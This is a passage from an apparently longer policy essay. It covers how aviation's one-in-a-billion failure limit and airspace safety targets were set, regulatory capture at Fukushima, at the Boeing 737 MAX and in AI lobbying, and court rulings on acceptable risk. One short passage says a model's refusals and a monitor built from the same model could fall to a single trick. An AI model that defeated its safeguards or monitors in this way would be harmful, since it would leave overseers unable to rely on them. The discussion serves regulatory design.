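Aviation's best-known safety limit allows each kind of catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. British engineers derived it from a rough accident rate and a convenient assumption while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Other experts adopted it without a vote in any legislature. It drew less public debate than nuclear safety goals, which regulators argued about openly for years.

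### From one in a million to one in a billion

In the late 1950s the Air Registration Board, which then certified British aircraft, had to decide whether airliners could land automatically in bad weather. According to FAA/EUROCONTROL's *A Concept Paper for Separation Safety Modeling* (1998), the board looked at nearly twenty landing accidents and found that airliners had about one accident per million landings. It required the automatic system to fail no more than once in ten million landings, pessimistically assuming that every failure would be fatal.

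British regulators used similar reasoning for Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's current guidance for manufacturers, sets out the steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems, so system failures should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours.
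3. An aircraft has no more than 100 *failure conditions* that could be catastrophic, such as the loss of all flight controls.
4. Each condition gets an equal share of the total.

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

The accident rate came from experience, but the 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption. Concorde's standard had originally limited only the total risk from all catastrophic failures. The regulators found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results, so they assumed there were 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total allowed risk by 100. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause a severe accident once in a million hours, which was the earlier rate for all causes combined.

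The target of one system-related accident in ten million hours was also less strict than the rule for automatic landing. It matched the existing rate, while the landing rule required a tenfold improvement. The regulators were mainly trying to stop new and more complex systems from making flying more dangerous.

E. Lloyd and W. Tye gave a different justification in *Systematic Safety*, a book that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority published in 1982. *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Ladkin, 2024) quotes the passage. Lloyd and Tye aimed for catastrophic system failures to "virtually never" occur in the life of a whole fleet. They also assumed 100 conditions, which again gives a total of one failure in ten million hours. At that rate, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one catastrophic failure about every 33 years, which they considered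 close to "virtually never".

This second justification depends on the size of the fleet. Ladkin counts 1,115 Boeing 787s in service. If each flies 3,000 hours a year, the same limit would allow a catastrophic system failure about every three years. A type with 10,000 aircraft could have three such failures a year. Real aircraft do much better, but meeting the limit no longer guarantees what Lloyd and Tye wanted. In *Consistent and up-to-date aviation safety targets*, Brooker (2016) complains more broadly that many aviation targets are decades old and that nobody has updated them as flying has become safer.

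### A number in the guidance

In 1970 the FAA began using terms such as "extremely improbable" in its rules on system failures. It gave this term a number only in 1982, in *System Design Analysis*, an advisory circular, which explains how manufacturers can show that they comply with a rule. The circular described extremely improbable events as so unlikely that engineers need not normally consider them, and put their probability at about one in a billion or less. The FAA wanted the calculations to support the judgement of its pilots and engineers, not to replace it.

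Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers therefore estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts, as nuclear analysts do. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, the chance that all three fail on that flight is one in a billion.

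The FAA doesn't treat the calculated failure rate as decisive. A manufacturer can propose another way of showing compliance, and a rate of three in a billion may still pass. But a rate below one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Engineers must also assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and design the aircraft to survive the failure. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* contained this principle in 1988.

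In a 2024 circular, the FAA kept the Concorde figure because service experience had shown that the resulting level of safety "continues to be acceptable", but it did not explain who had accepted that level. The circular has no force of law, and the statute behind the regulation contains no failure rate. Congress told the agency to set the minimum standards that its Administrator finds necessary for safety. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered clearer documentation of failures and pilots' response times but did not change the figure.

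The 2024 revision of the regulation shows who takes part in these decisions. Working groups of an industry advisory committee developed recommendations, the last in 2010. The FAA proposed a rule in December 2022, invited comments and published the final version in August 2024. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) names only manufacturers, trade associations and foreign regulators as commenters on the rule's definitions.

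Some of those definitions involved value judgements. Canada's regulator wanted any failure that kills someone to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused, partly because this would conflict with industry practice and European guidance. A failure that kills one passenger can therefore be classed as "hazardous", and the permitted rate for hazardous failures is 100 times that for catastrophic ones. Trade groups wanted the definition of "hazardous" to cover only people on board, but the FAA insisted on including others, such as ground crew. The public could have commented on both questions, but few people would have known that a rule about system safety assessments raised them.

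### How close aircraft may fly

Experts also decide how far apart aircraft must stay. Around 1950, controllers at Washington's airport began keeping aircraft three miles apart on radar. Three miles was a compromise between the controllers, who had suggested a smaller distance, and the pilots, who had suggested a larger one. An unpublished FAA staff study in the early 1970s concluded that "no rationale exists" for the American radar distances.

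The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, later promoted a more systematic method. Its experts choose a *target level of safety*, the highest rate of fatal accidents they will accept, and then work out how far apart aircraft must fly to meet it.

In 1975 an ICAO panel compared the risk of flying with the risks of everyday life. According to FAA/EUROCONTROL, the panel used British death rates to estimate that people in the healthiest age groups had a six-in-ten-million chance of dying in any hour. Flying had recently produced 10.5 fatal accidents per ten million hours. The six-in-ten-million figure looks wrong, because it implies that one in 190 of the healthiest people died each year, whereas Dutch ministers put the rate for children aged 10 to 14 at about one in 10,000. The mistake could be the panel's or FAA/EUROCONTROL's. Another study, by several countries, suggested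 a target of between one and six fatal accidents per ten million flying hours.

The same panel made a more consequential choice in 1988. Since the 1960s, aircraft above 29,000 feet had generally needed 2,000 feet of vertical separation, and rising fuel prices gave airlines a reason to want that halved. ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) describes how the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, Japan and four European countries studied the change. They proposed targets ranging from one to ten fatal accidents per billion flight hours. For the most part, they projected past accident rates forward, allowed for an improvement and assigned a share of the total to vertical collisions. Another approach was to adjust the target until the expected time between collisions seemed acceptable.

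The panel settled on a target of 2.5 per billion hours and concluded that aircraft could safely fly 1,000 feet apart vertically. The target covered only errors in how aircraft hold their height, not mistakes by pilots and controllers. In 1997 the North Atlantic became the first region to use the new distance, and its planning group added a target of five per billion hours for all causes.

Europe's target for air traffic control seems to have had an even less formal origin. Spriggs (2017), an air traffic engineer, recalls in *A different Historical Question* that "someone" took an accident rate per flight, applied an improvement factor, assumed flights last 90 minutes and rounded the answer. The result was 1.55 accidents per 100 million hours, which looks much more exact than the reasoning behind it.

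These targets don't work as strict limits either. ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) estimates the North Atlantic's vertical collision risk in 2025 at 22 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, more than four times the target. At that year's 2.39 million flight hours, the target allows one fatal accident about every 83 years, while the estimate implies one about every 19. There was no accident in 2025, and the risk had fallen by a third since 2024. Two long incidents accounted for 44% of the estimate, but it would have exceeded the target even without them.

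The region's mathematicians are now revising their model so that a few long incidents count for less. ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026) adds that a review starting this year will consider whether the target is realistic. Both may be sensible. But much the same officials and specialists oversee the airspace, estimate its risk and review the target, so outsiders have little protection if they relax the target because the region keeps missing it. AI developers that revise their own thresholds create a similar problem.

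### Why few people objected

Passengers choose to fly and benefit from the journey. They can't choose the failure rate, but they can stay at home or take a train. People under a flight path have less choice, though they make up a small share of those at risk. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European regulators plan to apply the one-in-a-billion rate to air taxis over crowded areas, where the risk to bystanders will matter more. With AI, most of the victims could be bystanders who made no choice comparable to buying a ticket.

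Aviation accidents are also hard to hide. Travel News' *ICAO report shows drop in aviation safety* reports 95 accidents worldwide in 2024, ten of them fatal, compared with 66 accidents in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that the January 2025 collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed more than 60 people, renewed public fears about flying. If the engineers had badly underestimated the danger, passengers would have found out and many would have stopped flying. Already in the 1920s, American manufacturers and operators asked for federal safety rules because they doubted that commercial aviation could grow without them.

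AI companies have asked for regulation too, but the public can't check their estimates of catastrophic risk against a count of catastrophes. Reports of smaller incidents would make those estimates easier to check. Airlines and controllers reported 661 events in the North Atlantic in 2025, and the mathematicians used them to estimate the risk of a collision even though none occurred that year. The incident reports that California now requires could serve a similar purpose for AI, but the law's definitions leave out many near misses.

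The public could also compare each generation of aircraft with the last. Fortune cites a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, which found one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings from 2018 to 2022, a large improvement on the 1960s. As long as flying kept getting safer, nobody had to decide how safe it should be. The British board knew that its method was better for comparing alternatives than for choosing an absolute level.

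AI regulators could likewise require each model to be no more dangerous than its predecessor, but no accident record shows how dangerous the predecessor was, and the public never accepted that level of risk. A plane crash kills hundreds of people at worst, and investigators and engineers can then find and fix the cause, whereas the worst AI catastrophes might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

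### Whether AI can borrow the method

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, argues that limits on the probability of harm are not yet practical for AI. It says aviation regulators could rely on empirical data and well-understood failures, whereas AI has little historical data, may fail in entirely new ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The forum accepts that such limits could provide a more direct basis for decisions "if and when" the probabilities can be estimated reliably.

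Copying the number itself would be a mistake. Suppose a model runs as a million copies around the clock, and each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of causing a catastrophe. Together the copies run for 8.76 billion hours a year, so we should expect about nine catastrophes in that time. A regulator would have to limit the combined risk from all copies, or from the whole industry.

Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that the practices that make airliners reliable transfer to other technologies much less easily than people think. Airliner designs change slowly, so manufacturers can learn from decades of service, while AI developers often replace a model within months.

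But the forum's account overstates how scientific aviation's starting point was. The landing rule was based on fewer than twenty accidents. The Concorde figure combined a rough accident rate, a guess about what caused the accidents and a round number of failure conditions. Regulators then applied it to an aircraft unlike any airliner in service at the time. They had an accident record to start from, but they did not wait until they could estimate every risk reliably.

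The FAA also regulates dangers that it can't reliably quantify, so manufacturers aren't free to decide for themselves how much safety is enough. It exempts evacuation equipment from the probability rule because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the chance of failure, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, including their software, it accepts a disciplined development process, which must be more rigorous where an error could do more harm.

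An AI regulator could borrow aviation's rule about single failures without setting any probability, by requiring developers to show that no single broken safeguard could lead to a catastrophe. The FAA counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. By that standard, a model's refusal to help with weapons and a monitor built from the same model might count as one safeguard, because the same trick could defeat both. The test would need to be stricter for AI because the FAA's analysis leaves out sabotage, and someone who wants to misuse a model will search for a way to defeat every safeguard at once.

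*Bounding the Black Box* proposes setting allowable AI failure rates partly on aviation's model. The forum wants developers, regulators and others to discuss the value judgements behind a limit, and that discussion doesn't have to wait for better measurements. In aviation, people could have debated whether one catastrophic failure in 33 years was rare enough without knowing how to calculate a hydraulic pump's reliability.

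## Regulatory capture

The FAA's one-in-a-billion limit was in force when the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the airliners then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed *regulatory capture*, a common explanation for why regulators tolerate more danger than their own rules allow. An agency that sets limits for AI could fail the same way, but people often allege capture without showing that it happened.

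### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture as cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

Capture in this sense doesn't require corruption. Officials may give in because they fear political retaliation or have come to see problems as the industry does. A decision that pleases a company isn't always a sign of capture, either. If an AI agency drops a safety test because both it and the developer examined the test and found it useless, the developer saves money and nobody is harmed.

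Regulators who depend on a company's knowledge are vulnerable to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and that the dominant technology companies supplying this expertise have their own interests. But an agency that relies on a company's data is captured only if the company uses that reliance to shift the agency's decisions.

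The economist George Stigler (1971) explained why small groups often get the regulation they want. If a weaker safety rule saved five AI developers $100 million each per year and cost 300 million people $5 each in expected harm, the public would lose $1.5 billion so that the developers could gain $500 million. But hardly anyone would study the rule for an afternoon to save $5, while each developer could spend tens of millions on lobbying and still profit. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese adds that voters who don't follow an issue can't reward the politicians who help them or punish those who don't.

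Stigler thought that industries usually win, and that researchers should infer a rule's true purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss regard this as far too easy a test, since almost every rule benefits somebody. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that others could challenge.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
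3. Show that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

In an 1892 letter, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to fight the new federal railway commission, arguing that such a body would come to take the "railroad view of things". The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

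Different kinds of capture may also have opposite effects on catastrophic AI risk. Stigler worried mostly about companies that use regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add *corrosive capture*, in which companies weaken the rules or their enforcement. Corrosive capture raises the risk directly, whereas a licensing system that unfairly excluded new developers would raise prices but might lower the risk by leaving fewer companies that could release something dangerous.

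### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and knocked out the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant, and the agency that regulated it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity to the plant. The regulators also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but did not order it to act. They had earlier told power companies that they did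 not need to consider a long blackout because it was unlikely, then asked the companies to write the justification for that decision.

The commission also condemned TEPCO's "manipulative management culture" and large influence on regulators, as the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) recalls in its ten-year review.

People near the plant probably faced a risk well above the official target. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had drafted a target of at most one severely damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Reuters reported after the accident that in 2007 TEPCO's own engineers had estimated the chance of a tsunami testing or overrunning the plant's defences at about 10% in 50 years, or roughly one in 500 a year. Not every such wave would have wrecked a reactor, but the estimate was about 20 times the target and should have prompted action.

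This case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the parliamentary commission documented both the missing rules and the industry's efforts to avoid them. But the commission's inquiry was one of four major ones, and according to *Lessons From Fukushima*, each of the bodies that set them up expected the others to be biased. The government's own inquiry put more weight on a failure to imagine such a disaster. The two explanations are compatible, since people more easily overlook a danger when acknowledging it would be expensive.

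In September 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency with a regulator outside the industry ministry and restricted the new regulator's staff from moving back to the parts of government that promote nuclear power.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. Under a programme that began in 2005, Boeing employees known as authorised representatives judge on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs comply with the rules.

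The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. In both crashes, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, traces what the FAA did not learn:

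- In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of the test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed.
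- In 2015 and 2016 authorised representatives asked inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. The FAA did not hear of the 2016 concerns.
- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the FAA agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Not all of this broke the FAA's rules. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, for example.

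After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. If the expected 4,800 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, one crash every three years would be

$$\frac{1}{3 \times 4{,}800 \times 3{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{43\text{ million}}$$

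per flight hour, about 23 times the one-in-a-billion limit. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The House Committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Its best evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a draft staff survey, 56% of employees in the FAA's certification service said that outside influence on the agency was too great and affected safety. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded reported "undue pressure".

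But neither the cables nor the lightning protection caused the crashes, and the history of MCAS looks at least as much like deception as capture, since an agency can't side with a company over a hazard it doesn't know about. In January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary also judged the delegation system sound overall. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the House Committee's: the FAA had delegated so much that it depended on Boeing's employees to tell it which hazards needed attention, and Boeing had reasons to keep quiet.

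In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say in who becomes an authorised representative, and introduced penalties for pressuring those representatives. The FAA must now also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain findings. The FAA took over the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of those inspections, in alternate weeks.

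When AI developers judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, they make a decision much like Boeing's choice of how to describe MCAS. If they conclude that it hasn't, the stricter safeguards and reviews never start. A regulator that delegates most testing should therefore make that judgment itself.

### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry influences it.

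| Channel | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda: which problems policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts interviewed mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that emphasised the wrong goals. Their opinions were informed, but we can't tell from them how often the industry succeeded in capturing regulation. Since the interviews, AI companies have become much richer and more active in politics.

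OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent roughly the same as OpenAI in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying across all subjects. Election spending has grown far more. In August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws. It raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

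Carpenter and Moss note that threats, like favours, can capture officials. A campaign against one legislator can discourage others from sponsoring similar bills, and this effect would go unseen because those bills would never be written. In the simplest version of Stigler's theory, an industry acts as a single bloc. Anthropic's donation means that the AI industry does not, but candidates still have good reason to care what AI companies think when AI money funds both sides.

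The RAISE Act shows how hard it is to prove capture. Technology companies and investors lobbied against the original bill, and the final act left out the bill's ban on unsafe models, which favoured the industry. But Governor Hochul's complaint about vagueness was also reasonable, and nobody has shown how much the lobbying contributed to the change.

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice with comments from hundreds of participants, but model developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave developers privileged access. In the United States, Politico reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been circulating its own AI bill in Congress, which safety advocates called weaker than the main bill already there.

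Legislators can reject or rewrite a company's draft, and it may contain good ideas. But they risk spending their time on the questions it raises and overlooking what it leaves out. For example, someone editing a draft about audits and deadlines may never ask why it sets no maximum level of risk.

Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own auditor. Being paid by the developer can raise doubts about an evaluator's work even when the work is honest. Epoch AI, a research group, built the mathematics test FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. Undisclosed funding would be a much more serious problem in a safety evaluation than in a mathematics test.

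People move between government and the AI industry in both directions. In 2025 President Trump chose Michael Kratsios, an executive at the AI data company Scale AI, as his science adviser. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, received ethics waivers that let him work on AI policy while keeping some technology investments. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, on condition that he not lobby the government for them for two years. Officials who hope for a job in the industry have a reason to avoid offending it, though none of these moves proves that anyone changed a decision.

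Governments are also customers of AI developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The US government also has a stake in AI sales, because CAISI, its main AI tester, belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes exports of American AI. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position before Fukushima. But the US government held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, which is hard to reconcile with strong capture by either company. A government that wants powerful models for its own use may also accept more risk without any company persuading it. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, but it would expose the public to the same risk.

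There is ample evidence of motive and opportunity for capture in AI policy, but no AI case yet comes as close as Fukushima to meeting all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test.

### Closeness as the price of competence

Regulators who keep their distance from AI companies may not understand what they are regulating, so a rule against hiring people from the industry would make an agency easier to fool.

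Partial capture can also be better than no regulation. Suppose unregulated AI carries a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, an ideal regulator would cut it to 0.1%, and lobbying weakens the actual regulator so that it cuts the chance only to 0.4%. The public loses a third of the possible benefit but is still much safer than without regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this *weak capture*, and use *strong capture* for cases where people would be better off if the regulation were removed or completely replaced.

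This is a good argument against abolishing an agency at the first sign of influence, but it leaves out the false reassurance an agency can provide. Olney thought the railway commission would be useful to his client because its supervision would satisfy the public while being almost entirely nominal. If official approval makes customers, insurers and legislators less careful, a weak regulator can do harm beyond the direct effects of its decisions.

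The argument also applies mostly to estimating the risk rather than choosing the limit, because officials can set the limit before they see a model or know which company the limit will inconvenience.

Groups outside the AI industry could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would attract groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. They might use safety rules to block useful products. A mandate covering only catastrophic risk would give them fewer opportunities to do this.

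### Which safeguards help

The best evidence on paying evaluators comes from Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on a random group of factories. Auditors were assigned by lottery and paid from a central fund, and other people rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded a limit on particulates, when 59% actually did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. But AI regulators could copy the whole package by charging every developer a levy and assigning the auditors themselves. There are few qualified AI auditors,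 though, and if a lottery had only three firms to draw from, each developer would soon be assigned one it had worked with before.

When an agency publishes its reasons, outsiders can more easily notice if it departs from its own limit. This helps less when only companies have the time to respond. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 US federal rules and nearly 1,700 public comments, and found that only business comments influenced the final rules. The notice-and-comment procedure that Khan recommends for AI would therefore need funding for people who can answer the companies in technical detail.

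Rotating inspectors between companies makes it harder for them to grow too close to one, but it wastes what they have learned about that company's systems. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an inspector would soon have worked with all of them. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have regulated is probably more useful, but it makes recruitment harder because AI companies pay far more than governments do.

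A more promising approach is to use rival experts. An agency could pay a second team to argue that a model is too dangerous, and give it the same access as the team that reviews the developer's case. If someone outside Boeing had been responsible for finding flaws in MCAS, its dependence on one sensor would have been an obvious place to start.

An article in ProMarket, an economics publication, suggests using an agreed index to check agencies systematically for capture, but acknowledges that there are no established measures or unbiased auditors. A simple first step for AI regulators would be to record every case in which managers overrule their technical staff, and whether the managers' decision was stricter or more lenient.

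### Whether other bodies are less exposed

Legislatures are at least as vulnerable to capture as agencies. Stigler's examples, truck weight limits and occupational licences, came mostly from state legislatures. Legislators also need campaign money, which agency officials don't. But weakening a statute requires a public vote in the legislature, while an agency can quietly relax its enforcement.

Federal judges in the United States serve for life and hear both sides, so campaign donations and job offers influence them less. But a large developer can hire the best experts, settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones that might set a helpful precedent.

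Companies would find the members of a citizens' assembly hardest to cultivate, because nobody knows who they are until the lottery and they soon return to their ordinary lives. But members depend heavily on the organisers, who choose the question, the briefing papers and the witnesses. Ten of the 17 experts in Wei and colleagues' study named influence over research as a means of regulatory capture, and that influence could reach the assembly too if most of the available AI experts have worked for developers or received their funding.

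## Courts as judges of acceptable risk

Judges have little to gain from AI companies, but they can rule only on cases that somebody brings. Acceptable risk comes before them in three ways. A company or campaign group may challenge an agency's limit as unlawful, an injured person may sue for damages, or someone may ask for an order to stop an activity before it hurts anyone. Judges who review an agency's limit mostly avoid choosing a level of acceptable risk themselves. They choose one indirectly when they award damages, and deciding whether to stop an activity in advance can force them to choose one outright. A bill drafted by Anthropic would have a federal court in Washington decide whether to issue such advance orders.

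### Reviewing a level that an agency chose

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for airborne benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. OSHA reasoned that nobody knew of a safe exposure to a carcinogen, so the law required the lowest level that companies could feasibly reach. It did not estimate how many workers the change would save. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Benzene case, the Supreme Court threw out the new limit by five votes to four.

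Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the plurality opinion that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, and that OSHA must first show a "significant risk". For example, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour that is 2% benzene.

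The examples look a million times apart, but one is for a single drink and the other for regular exposure. Someone who drank eight glasses of that water a day for 70 years would run a risk of

$$8 \times 365 \times 70 \times 10^{-9} \approx 0.0002$$

or about one in 5,000, only five times below the benzene example. Stevens did not mean either figure as a rule. He wrote that the requirement was no "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could err on the side of protecting workers. But OSHA has leaned on the one-in-a-thousand example in its later rules, so a judge's illustration became something close to a national benchmark without anybody having argued for it.

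OSHA brought back the limit of one part per million in 1987, and this time it quantified the risk. It estimated that exposure over a working life would kill 95 of every 1,000 workers at the old limit, compared with ten at the new one. The ruling led OSHA to produce better evidence for the same limit, but it also kept the looser limit in force for several more years.

The federal appeals court in Washington interpreted the word "safe" in the same year, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*. The Clean Air Act required limits on hazardous pollutants with an "ample margin of safety", and the EPA had based its rule for vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used in making plastics, on what the available technology could achieve. The environmental group that sued argued that emissions had to be zero if no level was known to be harmless. Judge Robert Bork rejected both positions. He ruled that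 the EPA first had to decide what risk was acceptable, without considering cost, and could consider cost and feasibility only when it added the margin. Bork did not name an acceptable level, but two years later the EPA decided that a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person was presumptively acceptable.

| Ruling | What the statute required | What the judges required | Level that followed |
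|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene, 1980 | "Safe or healthful" employment | Proof of a significant risk | OSHA treats about 1 in 1,000 over a working life as significant |
| Vinyl chloride, 1987 | An "ample margin of safety" | A decision on acceptable risk before any look at cost | EPA presumes about 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime to be acceptable |
| Colour additives, 1987 | No additive that causes cancer | Obedience to the text | Zero |

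The judges in these cases worked from the words that Congress had used, and where the words left room, an agency picked the number.

Courts have been even more reluctant to interfere with nuclear power. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed an appeals court that had overturned a rule on reactor waste because it thought the regulator's hearings hadn't tested the evidence hard enough. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Congress had chosen to try nuclear energy and that judges could not reopen that choice "under the guise of judicial review of agency action". In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tell its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although nobody had yet built a permanent repository. It held that a court must generally be "at its most deferential"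 when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* has since ended deference to agencies on what an ambiguous statute means, but not on predictions of this kind.

*Benzene* and *Baltimore Gas* can be reconciled because OSHA had not determined how large the risk was, while the nuclear regulator had estimated it, admitted the uncertainty and explained why it went ahead. Courts would probably uphold an AI agency's decision to block a model based on a contested but carefully explained risk estimate. An agency that argued only that nobody knows a safe level of AI capability could lose, depending on its statute.

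Judicial review also requires a government decision. A developer's safety framework is a private company's document, so nobody can challenge its level of risk in court the way the oil industry could challenge OSHA's standard.

### The Kalkar decision

Germany's Constitutional Court has dealt more directly with who should decide. In the 1970s a neighbour challenged the licence for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, then a new and controversial type. An administrative court asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament had made the law allowing such reactors specific enough.

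Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in August 1978 that parliament must decide for or against nuclear power because the choice affects citizens so deeply. Parliament had done so in the Atomic Energy Act, which requires precautions that match the current state of science and technology. It could use such open wording because a fixed list of requirements would soon have become outdated. Officials had to refuse a licence unless serious damage was practically impossible by the standards of the best current knowledge. But the court reasoned that a law demanding absolute safety would forbid almost every technology the state licenses, so all citizens have to bear the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of "practical reason".

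This partly answers the consent argument, because people need not agree to a residual risk individually if their parliament has openly accepted it for them. The court's condition was that parliament must reconsider its decision if new developments undermine the basis for it. The court did not put a number on "practically impossible", so engineers and licensing officials had to work out whether it meant, for example, one in a million or one in a billion a year.

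The court's reasoning applies poorly to frontier AI, at least in the United States, where Congress has never decided whether companies may build systems that could cause a catastrophe. The EU's AI Act comes closer to such a decision, since it allows models with systemic risks and requires their providers to mitigate them.

The judges had allowed the Kalkar reactor's residual risk, but politicians later declined to accept it. Builders finished the reactor in the 1980s, the state government would not let it start, and the federal government gave it up in 1991.

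### Paying for harm afterwards

One afternoon in January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was negligent, and wrote down what became known as the Hand formula. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss, an owner who skips the precaution is negligent when

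$$B < P \times L$$

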